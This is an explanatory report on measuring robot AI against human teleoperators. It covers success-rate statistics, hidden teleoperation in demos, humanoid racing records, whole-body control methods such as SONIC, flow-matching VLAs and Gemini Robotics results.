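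Breadth is harder to express in one number. One option is the share of tasks on an agreed list for which R reaches some threshold, such as 0.9. This is safer than averaging R over the tasks, because a robot that is twice as good as the operator at one task and hopeless at another would, on average, appear equal to the operator.

"Unseen" tasks also differ in how new they are. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, includes eight tasks with unfamiliar instructions, but the skills they require appear in the training data in other contexts. A policy could pass all eight without working out a new movement. Much smaller changes can make a policy fail. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes two policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and 0% after testers moved the objects slightly. In another test, changing the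 camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. A human operator should face the same changes, although most people would barely notice them.

Finally, a comparison should report the amount of practice behind every score, especially when applying the conditional requirement, which gives the AI and the person equal time to learn. The *RL-100* policies needed an average of 115 demonstrations per task, or nearly two hours of an operator's time, followed by about 12 hours of the robot's own attempts. With a new container, the pouring policy reached 60% after one to three hours of further training.

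### Results against human operators

These studies compare learned policies with people who teleoperated the same kind of robot on the same task. *Teleopit* (2026) used a humanoid that had to pick up a bottle and put it in a box.

| Study | Task | Operator | AI | AI divided by operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhAIL | Moving four kinds of object between bins | 330 items an hour | 64 items an hour (π0.5) | 0.19 |
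| *Teleopit* | Putting a bottle in a box | 96 of 100 | 18 of 20 (ACT), 19 of 20 (GR00T N1.7) | 0.94, 0.99 |
| *RL-100* | Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 17 successes in a fixed time (expert) | 20 successes | 1.18 |

AI had beaten people at narrow tasks before. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported near-perfect success and "super-human cycle times" on almost all its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot.

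Training methods probably explain part of the spread in results. In the two studies where AI overtook people, the robot improved by trial and error on one task at a time. PhAIL's policies only imitated about 13 hours of demonstrations across four kinds of object, and the testers used each developer's standard training recipe without tuning it. Better training might close some of the gap, and newer models may already have done so. *Teleopit*'s policies also learned by imitation and nearly matched the operator, but their task was a single grasp in a fixed setting, and the score didn't include speed.

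All these policies had trained on the task they were tested on, so the results are weak evidence about breadth. They show that an AI can control a robot arm better than a skilled operator at some tasks, but that the same kind of technology can be several times slower at an ordinary job such as emptying a bin.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in 9 of 25 trials, or 36%. Its true success rate, the one it would show over thousands of trials, could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

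(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.36 and n = 25, the formula becomes (0.437 ± 0.203)/1.154, which gives a range of 20% to 55% for the robot's true success rate. If an operator then succeeded in 15 of 25 trials, or 60%, the 24-point lead would still not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

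Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 well-known robotics papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. Measuring a success rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 380 trials. The policy in *Teleopit* succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, which gives a confidence interval of 76% to 99%, so it may match the operator or fail several times as often.

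Perfect scores need the same caution. *RL-100* reports 50 successes in 50 trials on several tasks. A robot with a true failure rate of 6% would get a perfect score in about one in 22 sets of 50 trials. That failure rate matters for a machine that has to repeat a job hundreds of times a day, and the Hindustan Times points out that this is much harder than doing the job once.

Besides running more trials, evaluators can get more information from each one by recording how long each success took, not just whether it came before a deadline. With this method, Arkhangelskiy could distinguish GR00T from ACT after 25 runs per object, but could not do so using success rates after 30. The method still could not distinguish GR00T from π0.5.

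### Why long tasks are so much harder

Making a meal or cleaning a room consists of many steps, and one failure can spoil the whole. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, then a task of k steps succeeds with probability

P = q^k

If a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. To complete nine such tasks in ten, it would need a 99.5% chance per step.

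R can also mislead, because a test made of short tasks will overrate an AI that is slightly less reliable than a person. By the formula, an operator who succeeds 99% of the time at each step completes 82% of the 20-step tasks. The AI looks nearly equal on single steps, with R = 0.96, but R falls to 0.44 over the whole task.

A robot that can recover from mistakes is more likely to finish a long task. If it notices each mistake and gets one more try with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both tries fail. This raises q, the chance that a step succeeds, from 95% to 99.75%, and the 20-step task then succeeds 95% of the time. A second try is possible only if the mistake can be undone, as when the robot drops a sock rather than an egg. Testers should time a long task from start to finish without helping, and record the step at which any failure occurs.

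### How demonstrations mislead

Most people see robots in videos and at launch events, where none of these precautions apply. The NESS (2025) suggests asking whether a robot is acting autonomously, repeating programmed movements or obeying a remote operator. The research group Epoch AI counts only autonomous actions when it assesses robots' abilities. At a Boston trade show, an engineer at the camera maker RealSense said that "most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or follow very specific paths, The Straits Times reported in *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*.

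The best-known case of hidden teleoperation occurred at a Tesla event near Los Angeles on October 10, 2024, where Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions, although the robots walked autonomously. One robot bartender said that a human was assisting it. Elon Musk did not mention the human assistance in his webcast remarks, and one investor who praised the event said it had fooled him. A robot can evidently walk autonomously while a person operates its arms, so a comparison needs to establish who or what controls each part of the performance.

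However, suspicion alone is poor evidence that a person is controlling a robot. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Viewers thought its operator had taken off a VR headset, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, notes that nobody knows what happened.

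The company 1X launched its $20,000 household robot Neo in October 2025 as ready for consumers. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes Stern's account of trying it for the Wall Street Journal. A person in a VR headset controlled the robot, which took two minutes to fold a shirt. Fortune (2025) confirms that Neo did none of the tasks in her test autonomously. Because Stern disclosed the operator, her test works as a rough operator baseline for how well a person could fold a shirt with that robot and headset, but it gives no evidence about Neo's AI.

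Makers' labels can help detect teleoperation, but they are often missing and rest on the maker's word. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small website Token Runner, checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three claimed autonomy, all from Figure, and five left it unclear whether the robot was teleoperated. A complete record of the commands the robot received is better evidence, as is an independent observer who can see where the commands come from. Cutting the robot's network connection is a less conclusive test, because it would stop a remote operator but also any policy that runs on a distant server.

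Partial human help is harder to spot. In *SAPS* (2026), people steered a robot that was also following a learned policy, and the combination succeeded more often on real hardware than either the policy or the people alone. The people intervened for less than half the time. A developer could truthfully call the result "mostly autonomous", but that would credit the AI with work it could not have done alone.

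Some demonstrations of humanoid robots don't use a real robot. In 2026, a company called Qualia posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes, and its founder then admitted that "the humanoid is not a real robot", as Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake* reports. Tesla announced its own humanoid in 2021 with an actor in a bodysuit. Seeing the machine in person is enough to tell whether it is real.

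Editing can make a video misleading even when the robot is real and autonomous. At five times normal speed, a robot that took two minutes to fold a shirt appears to do it in 24 seconds. A visible clock, running water or people walking past will usually reveal the speed-up. Cuts hide failures between steps. A video that joins 20 successful steps from different attempts may show a task that the robot has never completed, and viewers need a continuous shot to rule this out.

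A single continuous shot may still be the best of many attempts. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Viewers need to know how many attempts the makers filmed, and preferably to see them all. PhAIL publishes video and sensor records of every run for this reason.

The makers may also have prepared the scene by placing each object exactly where it lay during training. Even an unedited video would not show whether they did, and the LIBERO results show how completely a policy can depend on such placement. A visitor can test for this by moving the objects, turning the shirt inside out or bringing a different one, and then asking a person to teleoperate the robot under the same changed conditions.

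## Running, balance and athletic movement

Robots have done best against people at running. In 2026, humanoids ran 100 metres, 1,500 metres and a half-marathon faster than any person ever has. A humanoid needs whole-body control to run, which means coordinating its legs, torso, arms and hands to stay balanced while it works.

### How a humanoid learns to move

Humanoids usually learn whole-body control by reinforcement learning in simulation. A policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. A humanoid learning from scratch on a real floor would break long before it could walk. In a simulator, a fall does no damage, and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once.

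Someone has to decide what to reward. A reward for walking forward does not teach a robot to dance or get up off the ground, so each new skill would need its own carefully designed reward. Copying people avoids much of this work. Researchers record human movements with motion-capture equipment, adapt the recordings to the robot's proportions, and reward the policy at every moment for being close to the recorded pose. A simple tracking reward is

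r = exp(−d²/σ²)

where d is the distance between a part of the robot's body and its place in the recording, and σ sets how much error to tolerate. If σ is 30 cm, a robot whose pelvis is 10 cm out of place earns 0.89 of a possible 1. At 30 cm it earns 0.37, and at 60 cm only 0.02. The policy can therefore learn which part of a movement went wrong, and not merely that the robot fell over at the end.

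No simulator matches reality exactly, so researchers vary the simulated physics at random during training. They change how slippery the floor is, how much the robot weighs and how that weight is distributed, and they give the robot sudden pushes. A policy that works under all these conditions will probably also work on a real robot, even though nobody knows that robot's exact friction and balance.

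A simulator also contains information that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as its true speed over the ground. Many developers use this information in two stages. They first train a teacher policy that receives the full state of the simulation, s. Then they train a student policy that receives only the readings of sensors the real robot has, o, and adjust it to reduce the difference between its actions and the teacher's:

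‖π_student(o) − π_teacher(s)‖²

The student usually receives a short history of readings, which partly makes up for what it cannot measure. If the feet have just slid further than usual, for example, the floor is probably slippery. Finally, developers run the finished policy on a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

### SONIC

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Robotics* in 2026) used this approach on an unusually large scale. The Nvidia team started with 700 hours of recorded human movement, including dancing, sword fighting, limping and using tools. They discarded movements that their robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 motorised joints, could not perform, which left 611 hours. Training took seven days on 128 AI chips, each simulating 4,096 robots, for a total of more than half a million robots at once.

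The SONIC policy receives the angle and speed of every joint, the rotation of the body, the direction of gravity and its own recent actions. It also receives the next stretch of the movement to copy. Fifty times a second it outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller in the joint turns the target into a turning force:

τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d v

Here a is the target angle, q is the actual angle, v is the joint's speed, and K_p and K_d are constants. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second damps the movement so that the joint doesn't overshoot.

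SONIC's reward combines several terms like the one above. The tolerance σ is 30 cm for the pelvis and 10 cm for the head, wrists and ankles, whose positions also count four times as much. The policy loses points for jerky commands and for pushing joints past their limits. Training varied the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6, shifted the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 cm in a given direction, and added pushes that changed its horizontal speed by up to half a metre per second each way.

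Luo and colleagues trained their policy without a separate teacher. They gave the simulator's full information to a critic, a second network used only in training, which estimates future reward to help judge each action. The policy learned from noisy readings like a real robot's, so it could go straight onto the robot.

In simulation, the policy copied 99.6% of 7,016 recordings of types of movement it had not been trained on. A much smaller version copied 98.0%, so it failed five times as often. The physical robot completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. It also stayed upright and kept going when the researchers dropped an 11 kg object on it from above head height.

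These success rates measure balance and posture more than precision. In the simulated tests, a movement failed if the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 cm too high or too low, but drifting across the floor did not count. The feet were the least accurate part of the real robot, averaging 54 mm from their targets, compared with 29 mm in simulation. Contact with a real floor is hard to simulate. A robot that misplaces its feet by 5 cm may still dance well but have trouble on a narrow step.

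The SONIC policy covers a broad range of movements without sacrificing ordinary walking and running. In simulated tests at speeds of up to 5 metres per second, it stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, while OpenHomie, a controller designed for locomotion, stayed upright in 86. OpenHomie fell mostly above 2 metres per second, and in a separate test below that speed it stayed upright in up to 95% of runs. SONIC is weaker at movements that keep the body in complicated contact with the ground, such as crawling like a zombie or sitting cross-legged. The team removed some movements, including stair climbing, before training.

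### High-level commands and low-level balance

SONIC can copy a movement but cannot decide which movement would be useful. In many humanoid systems a slower, high-level model makes that decision and a fast, low-level controller carries it out. Following the general form that Kadam and Parsa give, and leaving out the details,

z_t = π_high(images, instruction)

a_t = π_low(body sensors, z_t)

where z_t is the command that passes from one to the other.

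*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical two-part control system on a Unitree G1 robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) from Google DeepMind receives images from two cameras on the robot's head. It sends target angles for the arms and hands, a speed across the floor and a heading to a controller trained with reinforcement learning, which turns them into commands for all the joints. When the robot reaches forward for a plate, the VLA does not have to calculate how far the hips must move back to prevent a fall.

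The same command can produce different movements, depending on delays, contact with objects and how closely the joints follow their targets. The form of the command can also affect whether the robot completes a task. Luo and colleagues connected a VLA to SONIC and had the robot pick up a drink can, carry it to a bin, open the lid by stepping on a pedal and throw the can in. The robot never completed the task when the VLA described each pose of the body explicitly, but it succeeded in six of ten trials when the VLA used a compact code for movements that SONIC had learned in training. The failures with explicit poses therefore did not show that the VLA was unable to learn the task.

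This arrangement also limits what a human-operator baseline can measure. When Chen and colleagues' operators teleoperate the G1 with a headset, hand controllers and ankle trackers, they rely on the same learned controller as the VLA to keep the robot upright. Comparing the operators with the VLA therefore tests their choice of movements but not their ability to balance the robot.

### The Beijing half-marathon

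On April 19, 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won Beijing's half-marathon for robots in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record was 57:20, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon the month before (Yang and Li, 2026, *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*). The winning robot of 2025 took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. That race had 21 robots, only six of which finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), and more than 100 robots took part in 2026.

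About 40% of the robots in the 2026 Beijing half-marathon navigated the course autonomously, and people steered the others by remote control, according to PBS NewsHour's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). One robot fell at the start and another ran into a barrier. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19. However, the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. This raised the Honor robot's time to about 57:59, so an autonomous robot won the title.

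Both Honor robots were of the same type, so their unadjusted times allow a rough comparison between autonomous control and a human operator. The autonomous robot took 4% longer. The comparison uses only one run by each robot, and it mainly covers steering and pacing. Nobody can balance a running robot by controlling its joints remotely, so a program must have moved the legs in both cases.

The comparison with Kiplimo is less informative about AI, because the result also depends on the robot's body. Honor gave Lightning 95 cm legs, modelled on those of outstanding athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. But this hardware would not have been enough without a controller that could keep the robot upright at an average of 7 metres per second for 50 minutes.

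AI researchers had expected this kind of result about two years later. In a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts, they estimated when a two-legged robot would be able to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. The median answer gave it an even chance by about 2028. Lightning's average pace in Beijing was equivalent to 11:57 for 5 km, which is faster than the 12:35 that Joshua Cheptegei ran on a track in 2020. A robot that can keep up this pace for four times the distance could presumably win a 5 km race.

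### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Four months later, 2,056 robots from 666 teams competed in Beijing at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). The table compares the best results reported in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) with the winning results of 2025, reported by the Beijing city government and The Robot Report.

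| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.5 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| High jump | 0.96 m (standing) | 2.88 m (standing) | 2.45 m (running) |

The robot jumped from a standing start, while human high jumpers take a run-up and curl their bodies over the bar. A run-up helps a jumper go higher, so the robot's result is more impressive without one, but its movement was simpler.

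The races also differed in how much people could help. In 2025, people manually operated the robots that won the 400 m and 1,500 m. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April that the 100 m would be fully autonomous in 2026, but mentioned no such rule for the longer races. The 100 m is therefore the clearest evidence about AI. The fastest robot in that race took 60% less time than the 2025 winner.

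The champion also had trouble stopping. It and several other runners crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and sparks flew from some of them as staff rushed in with fire extinguishers. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that almost all the runners left on stretchers. The robotics analyst Scott Walter told Live Science that the machines were "barely humanoid". To save weight, their builders had removed the hands, wrists and some joints in the shoulders, hips and ankles. He said they could only accelerate in a straight line and could not run the bend to slow down. He must have meant only the sprinters, because the same model, Tiangong Ultra, won the 1,500 m in a skating oval, where a race of that length has to include bends.

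Walter nevertheless considers locomotion "mostly solved", and he seems to be right about running on a flat, prepared surface. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that balance, control and impacts become harder to manage as speed increases, so the sprint depended on control as well as motors. He considers other abilities harder to achieve and more important, such as stopping safely, recognising an unexpected obstacle and continuing to work after a mistake.

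### Table tennis

A table tennis player has to respond to each ball, unlike a sprinter, who can run much the same way every time. The best robot player is Ace, an arm with eight joints that Sony AI trained by reinforcement learning. In April 2025 it beat elite players but no professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that in December it won three of its four matches, losing to one of the two professionals it faced. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace beat seven ranked professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26, under official rules.

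Ace shows that an AI can see, decide and move fast enough to beat some of the world's best table tennis players. It is much weaker evidence that a humanoid could do the same, because Ace has no legs to balance on and follows the ball with nine cameras around the table, while a person has two eyes in a moving head.

Humanoids play at a lower level. At the Games they played only one another, without operators, and a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 11–0, 11–7. *PKU-BAAI Team Crowned Champions at World Humanoid Robot Games* (Lee, 2026) reports that the winning robot learned to serve on its own only on the eve of the competition. The losing finalist, a robot from the University of Hong Kong, also exchanged shots with the former Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening ceremony, according to HKU (2026). This was a demonstration, so Ding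 may have hit easy balls to keep the rally going. However, unlike Ace, the humanoids had to keep their balance while tracking and returning the ball.

### The blind gymnast

Jim Fan compared robots to a blindfolded gymnast, which describes SONIC almost literally because its controller has no camera. It can't detect a kerb until a foot hits it. New sensor readings arrive every 20 milliseconds, so the correction can begin almost at once, but the leg is already in the wrong place. A camera that detected the kerb 4 metres ahead would give a robot running at 4 metres per second one second to adjust its stride. The random changes in SONIC's training don't remove the problem, because they include slippery floors and pushes but no steps.

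A high-level model with cameras helps only if it reacts in time. The VLA in *CLIFT* plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the whole plan before the VLA makes another. A robot walking at 1 metre per second could travel 1.6 metres in that time without responding to anything new in the camera images. This is acceptable when the robot is approaching a table, but not when a child runs in front of it.

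One remedy is to scatter trip hazards at random through the simulation, but this prepares a robot only for hazards a programmer has thought of. The Hindustan Times describes a more ambitious approach, in which the robot trains inside a world model, a learned simulator that works like an interactive video of a real scene. Wayve and Waymo already train self-driving cars this way. But world models are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, so someone still has to record a wide range of real situations.

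Some humanoids in the 2026 work did use vision to guide their movement. In Luo and colleagues' pedal task, the VLA used camera images to direct one foot to the pedal while the robot balanced on the other, and the robot opened the bin in seven of ten trials. The table tennis humanoids combined sight and balance at much higher speed. In both cases the developers knew in advance what the robot would have to look for, whereas the kerb in Fan's example is dangerous because the robot has not been prepared for it.

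Walter would not be surprised if a robot attempted the human decathlon record in 2027. That would test control more broadly than the 2026 records did, because a single body would need to throw and pole-vault as well as run. But decathlon competitors know where every hurdle is. The organisers of the next Games could test for the blind gymnast problem by placing a kerb somewhere along the 100 m track without telling the teams where.

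## Manipulation with hands and grippers

The sprinting robots in Beijing had no hands. Most physical work needs them because it consists of manipulation, which means moving or changing objects by touching them. Robots are further from human level at manipulation than at running. When Google DeepMind released its robot model Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, it reported success rates ranging from 92% for unscrewing a light bulb to 32% for a task with a dustpan, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

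### From camera image to movement

Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), like many of the leading systems for manipulation. To build a VLA, developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text to match words to what things look like. They then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks.

A VLA cuts each camera image into small squares and converts each square into a vector, a list of numbers representing what it shows. It also converts each word or part of a word in the instruction into a vector. A third input is the robot's joint readings, called proprioception. The humanoid that Chen and colleagues used supplies one regular and one wide-angle image, the angles of its upper-body joints, the tilt and heading of its torso, and its height above the floor.

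The network has many layers, each of which updates every vector using information from the others. By the last layer, the vectors for the squares where a watering can appears also contain information about the instruction to pick it up and the arm's current position.

The VLA outputs a block of future actions, which engineers call an action chunk. Suppose a robot needs 20 target values 50 times a second. A block lasting 1.6 seconds, the length Chen and colleagues used, would contain 1.6 × 50 × 20 = 1,600 numbers. The robot carries out the block, the cameras take new images, and the VLA computes the next block.

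Choosing actions in blocks lets a robot use a large network that may be too slow to run 50 times a second. It also makes the robot less likely to waver between two good ways of grasping a cup, as it may when it decides afresh at every moment. The drawback, as with walking robots, is a slow reaction to anything unexpected. People automatically tighten their grip on a slipping object in about a tenth of a second. A robot would need a faster controller in its hand or arm to respond to slipping as quickly.

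Some newer policies also predict what the cameras will see next. *HuGe* (2026), a study of training methods for humanoids, calls these world-action models and notes that developers build them on networks that predict video. Kadam and Parsa's examples include Cosmos Policy, a video model adapted for control and planning.

### Flow matching

The obvious way to train a policy, which is to have it predict the recorded action and penalise the squared error, fails when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a cup stands between a robot's hand and a spoon, and the hand passes 10 cm to the left of the cup's centre in half of the recordings and 10 cm to the right in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 0 cm, which sends the hand into the cup.

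Flow matching avoids this by teaching the network to turn random noise into an action in small steps. Physical Intelligence's π models and Nvidia's GR00T both use it. DeepMind may use another method, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists that model's output only as "Robot actions as numerical values". Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a recorded action block a, and draw a block of random noise e of the same size.
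2. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: x = t·a + (1 − t)·e. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action.
3. Give the network x and t, along with the sensor readings o and the instruction g, and have it predict a − e. This is the rate at which x changes as t increases, because dx/dt = a − e.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the error ‖v(x, t, o, g) − (a − e)‖², where v is its prediction.

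For example, suppose one recorded joint angle is 0.8 radians, the noise is −0.4 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct rate is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Starting at −0.1 and moving at that rate until t = 1 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the recorded angle.

When the robot is working, it has no recorded action to aim for. It starts from fresh noise at t = 0 and repeatedly moves a short distance in the direction the network predicts:

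x_{t+Δ} = x_t + Δ·v(x_t, t, o, g)

With Δ = 0.1, ten steps lead from noise to a finished action block. Mathematicians call this numerical integration.

The network never knows which action and which noise produced a mixture, so the best it can do is predict the average of a − e over all the pairs that could have. Since e = (x − t·a)/(1 − t), the difference a − e equals (a − x)/(1 − t), and the best prediction is

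v(x, t) = (E[a | x, t] − x)/(1 − t)

where E[a | x, t] is the average of the recorded actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x.

This weighting keeps the hand away from the cup. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that halfway through (t = 0.5) the mixture is 3 cm to the right of centre. To produce that mixture, a recording that passed on the right needs noise of −4 cm, and one that passed on the left needs noise of 16 cm. Smaller noise is more likely, so the chance that the recording passed on the right is 77%. The weighted average of the two paths is 5.4 cm to the right of centre, further right than the mixture, so the next step goes right. As t approaches 1, the probability of one side approaches 100%. Noise that starts on either side of centre ends up at the path on that side, so the hand almost never takes the average path.

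A policy trained this way imitates the range of things people did, including their mistakes. The error formula doesn't reward success, so developers who want a robot to outperform its demonstrations have to add something else, such as the trial and error used in *RL-100*.

### Gemini Robotics 2

DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. DeepMind's earlier robot models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the new model also makes Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, walk and crouch. Given a single instruction, Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a green bin at the bottom.

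A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, does the planning. It monitors the room, divides a long task into steps, sends each step to the VLA and checks whether the step succeeded. This lets the robot attempt tasks that last several minutes and retry steps that fail.

DeepMind tested the same trained VLA on three combinations of robot and hand. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) and Humanoid.guide give the same eleven results from DeepMind's charts.

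| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
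| | Sorting varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Neither account gives the number of trials. The SharpaWave figures are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, the true success rate could be from 20% to 55% for screwing in a bulb and from 75% to 98% for unscrewing one. Luck therefore can't explain the difference between those two tasks, but it could easily explain the order of the four tasks below 50%.

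Picking things up from the floor was much harder than picking them up from a shelf. Two plausible reasons are that the robot has to crouch and lean forward while it reaches, so small errors in posture move the hand, and that the arm may hide the object from the cameras in the head. The published rates do not separate failures of posture from failures of grip.

The results also do not show whether DeepMind is ahead of or behind its competitors. Utomo, who writes for a company that sells customer-service AI, looked for equivalent figures from four other robot developers. Physical Intelligence had published results relative to a baseline, while Figure, Tesla and Unitree had published no success rates for individual tasks. Critics can quote DeepMind's 32%, but they have no comparable figure for a company that releases only videos.

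DeepMind's test of its planner with different controllers comes closest to a human-operator baseline. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person teleoperating a robot and 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot. The VLA score was therefore 81% of the human-operated score, up from 76% with the previous planner (48.6% against 63.6%). A person may also do better by guessing what a vague instruction meant, so manual skill may not explain the whole gap. Utomo does not describe the tasks or confirm that they were the same for both, and the scores don't measure speed, where the robot probably compares much worse. Parada concedes that the robots have "more to advance in movement speed", and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that they pause to work out moves a person makes without thinking.

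### Five fingers against two

The SharpaWave hands averaged 48.8% over their five tasks, and the grippers averaged 80.9% over three. DeepMind acknowledges in a caption quoted by Utomo that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". But the grippers weren't tested on tying a trash bag, nor the hands on precise insertion, so the averages mix the difficulty of using the hand with the difficulty of the task. The Inspire hands, which also have five fingers, picked objects off a shelf about as reliably as the grippers picked and placed them, so extra fingers seem to do little harm when the task is easy.

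There are still good reasons to expect a complicated hand to be harder for a policy to control. The policy must output more values at every moment. Two arms with seven joints each need 14 values. Two simple grippers bring the total to 16, while two SharpaWave hands, with 22 degrees of freedom each, bring it to 58. The training recordings also have to cover every extra joint.

Contact also makes fingers harder to control than a pincer. A pincer holds an object between two flat pads, and the object usually stays in place once the pincer has closed. Fingers that roll or turn an object have to let go and take hold again, one after another, and each change of contact suddenly changes the forces on the object. If one fingertip lands a few millimetres off, the object may tilt, and the next finger then arrives at the wrong place. The fingers also hide the object from the cameras when its position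 matters most.

Good demonstrations are also harder to record for multi-fingered hands, because the limitations of teleoperation matter more when the operator has to place many fingers than when they only have to open and close a pincer at the right moment.

A better test would give both kinds of hand the same tasks and measure a human-operator baseline for each.

### Why screwing in is harder than unscrewing

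The two bulb tasks used the same robot, hands and policy, so the difference must come from the tasks. When the robot unscrews a bulb, the socket holds the bulb in place, and the thread keeps it straight and guides it outwards. If a finger slips, it can take hold again.

To screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line it up with a socket that its hand may hide. It has to find the start of the thread and turn while pressing gently, because a tilted bulb can jam. During the first turns the thread barely holds the bulb, so the robot must support it whenever the fingers change grip. It also has to stop before overtightening the bulb. Utomo similarly describes unscrewing as forgiving, but says screwing in requires the robot to stay aligned while it applies a turning force.

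If turning the bulb succeeds 92% of the time in either direction, then as a rough estimate, the extra steps needed to screw it in succeed about 39% of the time (0.36/0.92). People often do these steps by feel. They may turn the bulb backwards until they feel a small drop, a sign that the threads have met, and then turn it forwards. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists screwing in a light bulb as an example of the model's new dexterity, although the model failed at this nearly two times out of three.

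### New robot bodies in a few hours

Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. It inherits motion transfer, a technique that helps a policy apply what it learned on one body to another. Without such a technique, developers would have to collect a large new set of recordings for every robot.

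A model can adapt to a new robot without controlling it reliably. DeepMind's model card for On-Device 2 reports tests on two robots that the model first encountered during this final stage of training. As the hours of training data for each task increased, its success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a small robot arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, but the newer model still failed at nearly half of its attempts on the SO101 and a quarter on the Dexmate.

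The claim also covers a limited range of bodies. The model card lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a known limitation, along with tasks unlike those in the training data. DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots. The figure of 200 examples therefore does not show that a VLA could learn to control a humanoid with five-fingered hands from as few examples.

### Version 2.5 and the claim of human-level dexterity

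In July, Parada said Google DeepMind was still working towards human-level dexterity. The company released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and on the product page it promises "human-level dexterity" with hands that have 22 degrees of freedom.

The newer model is clearly better. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Depending on the task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than in earlier versions, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so the earlier 40% success rate for the ziplock bag would rise to between 52% and 80%. A robot that works 30% faster than a very slow one may still be slow.

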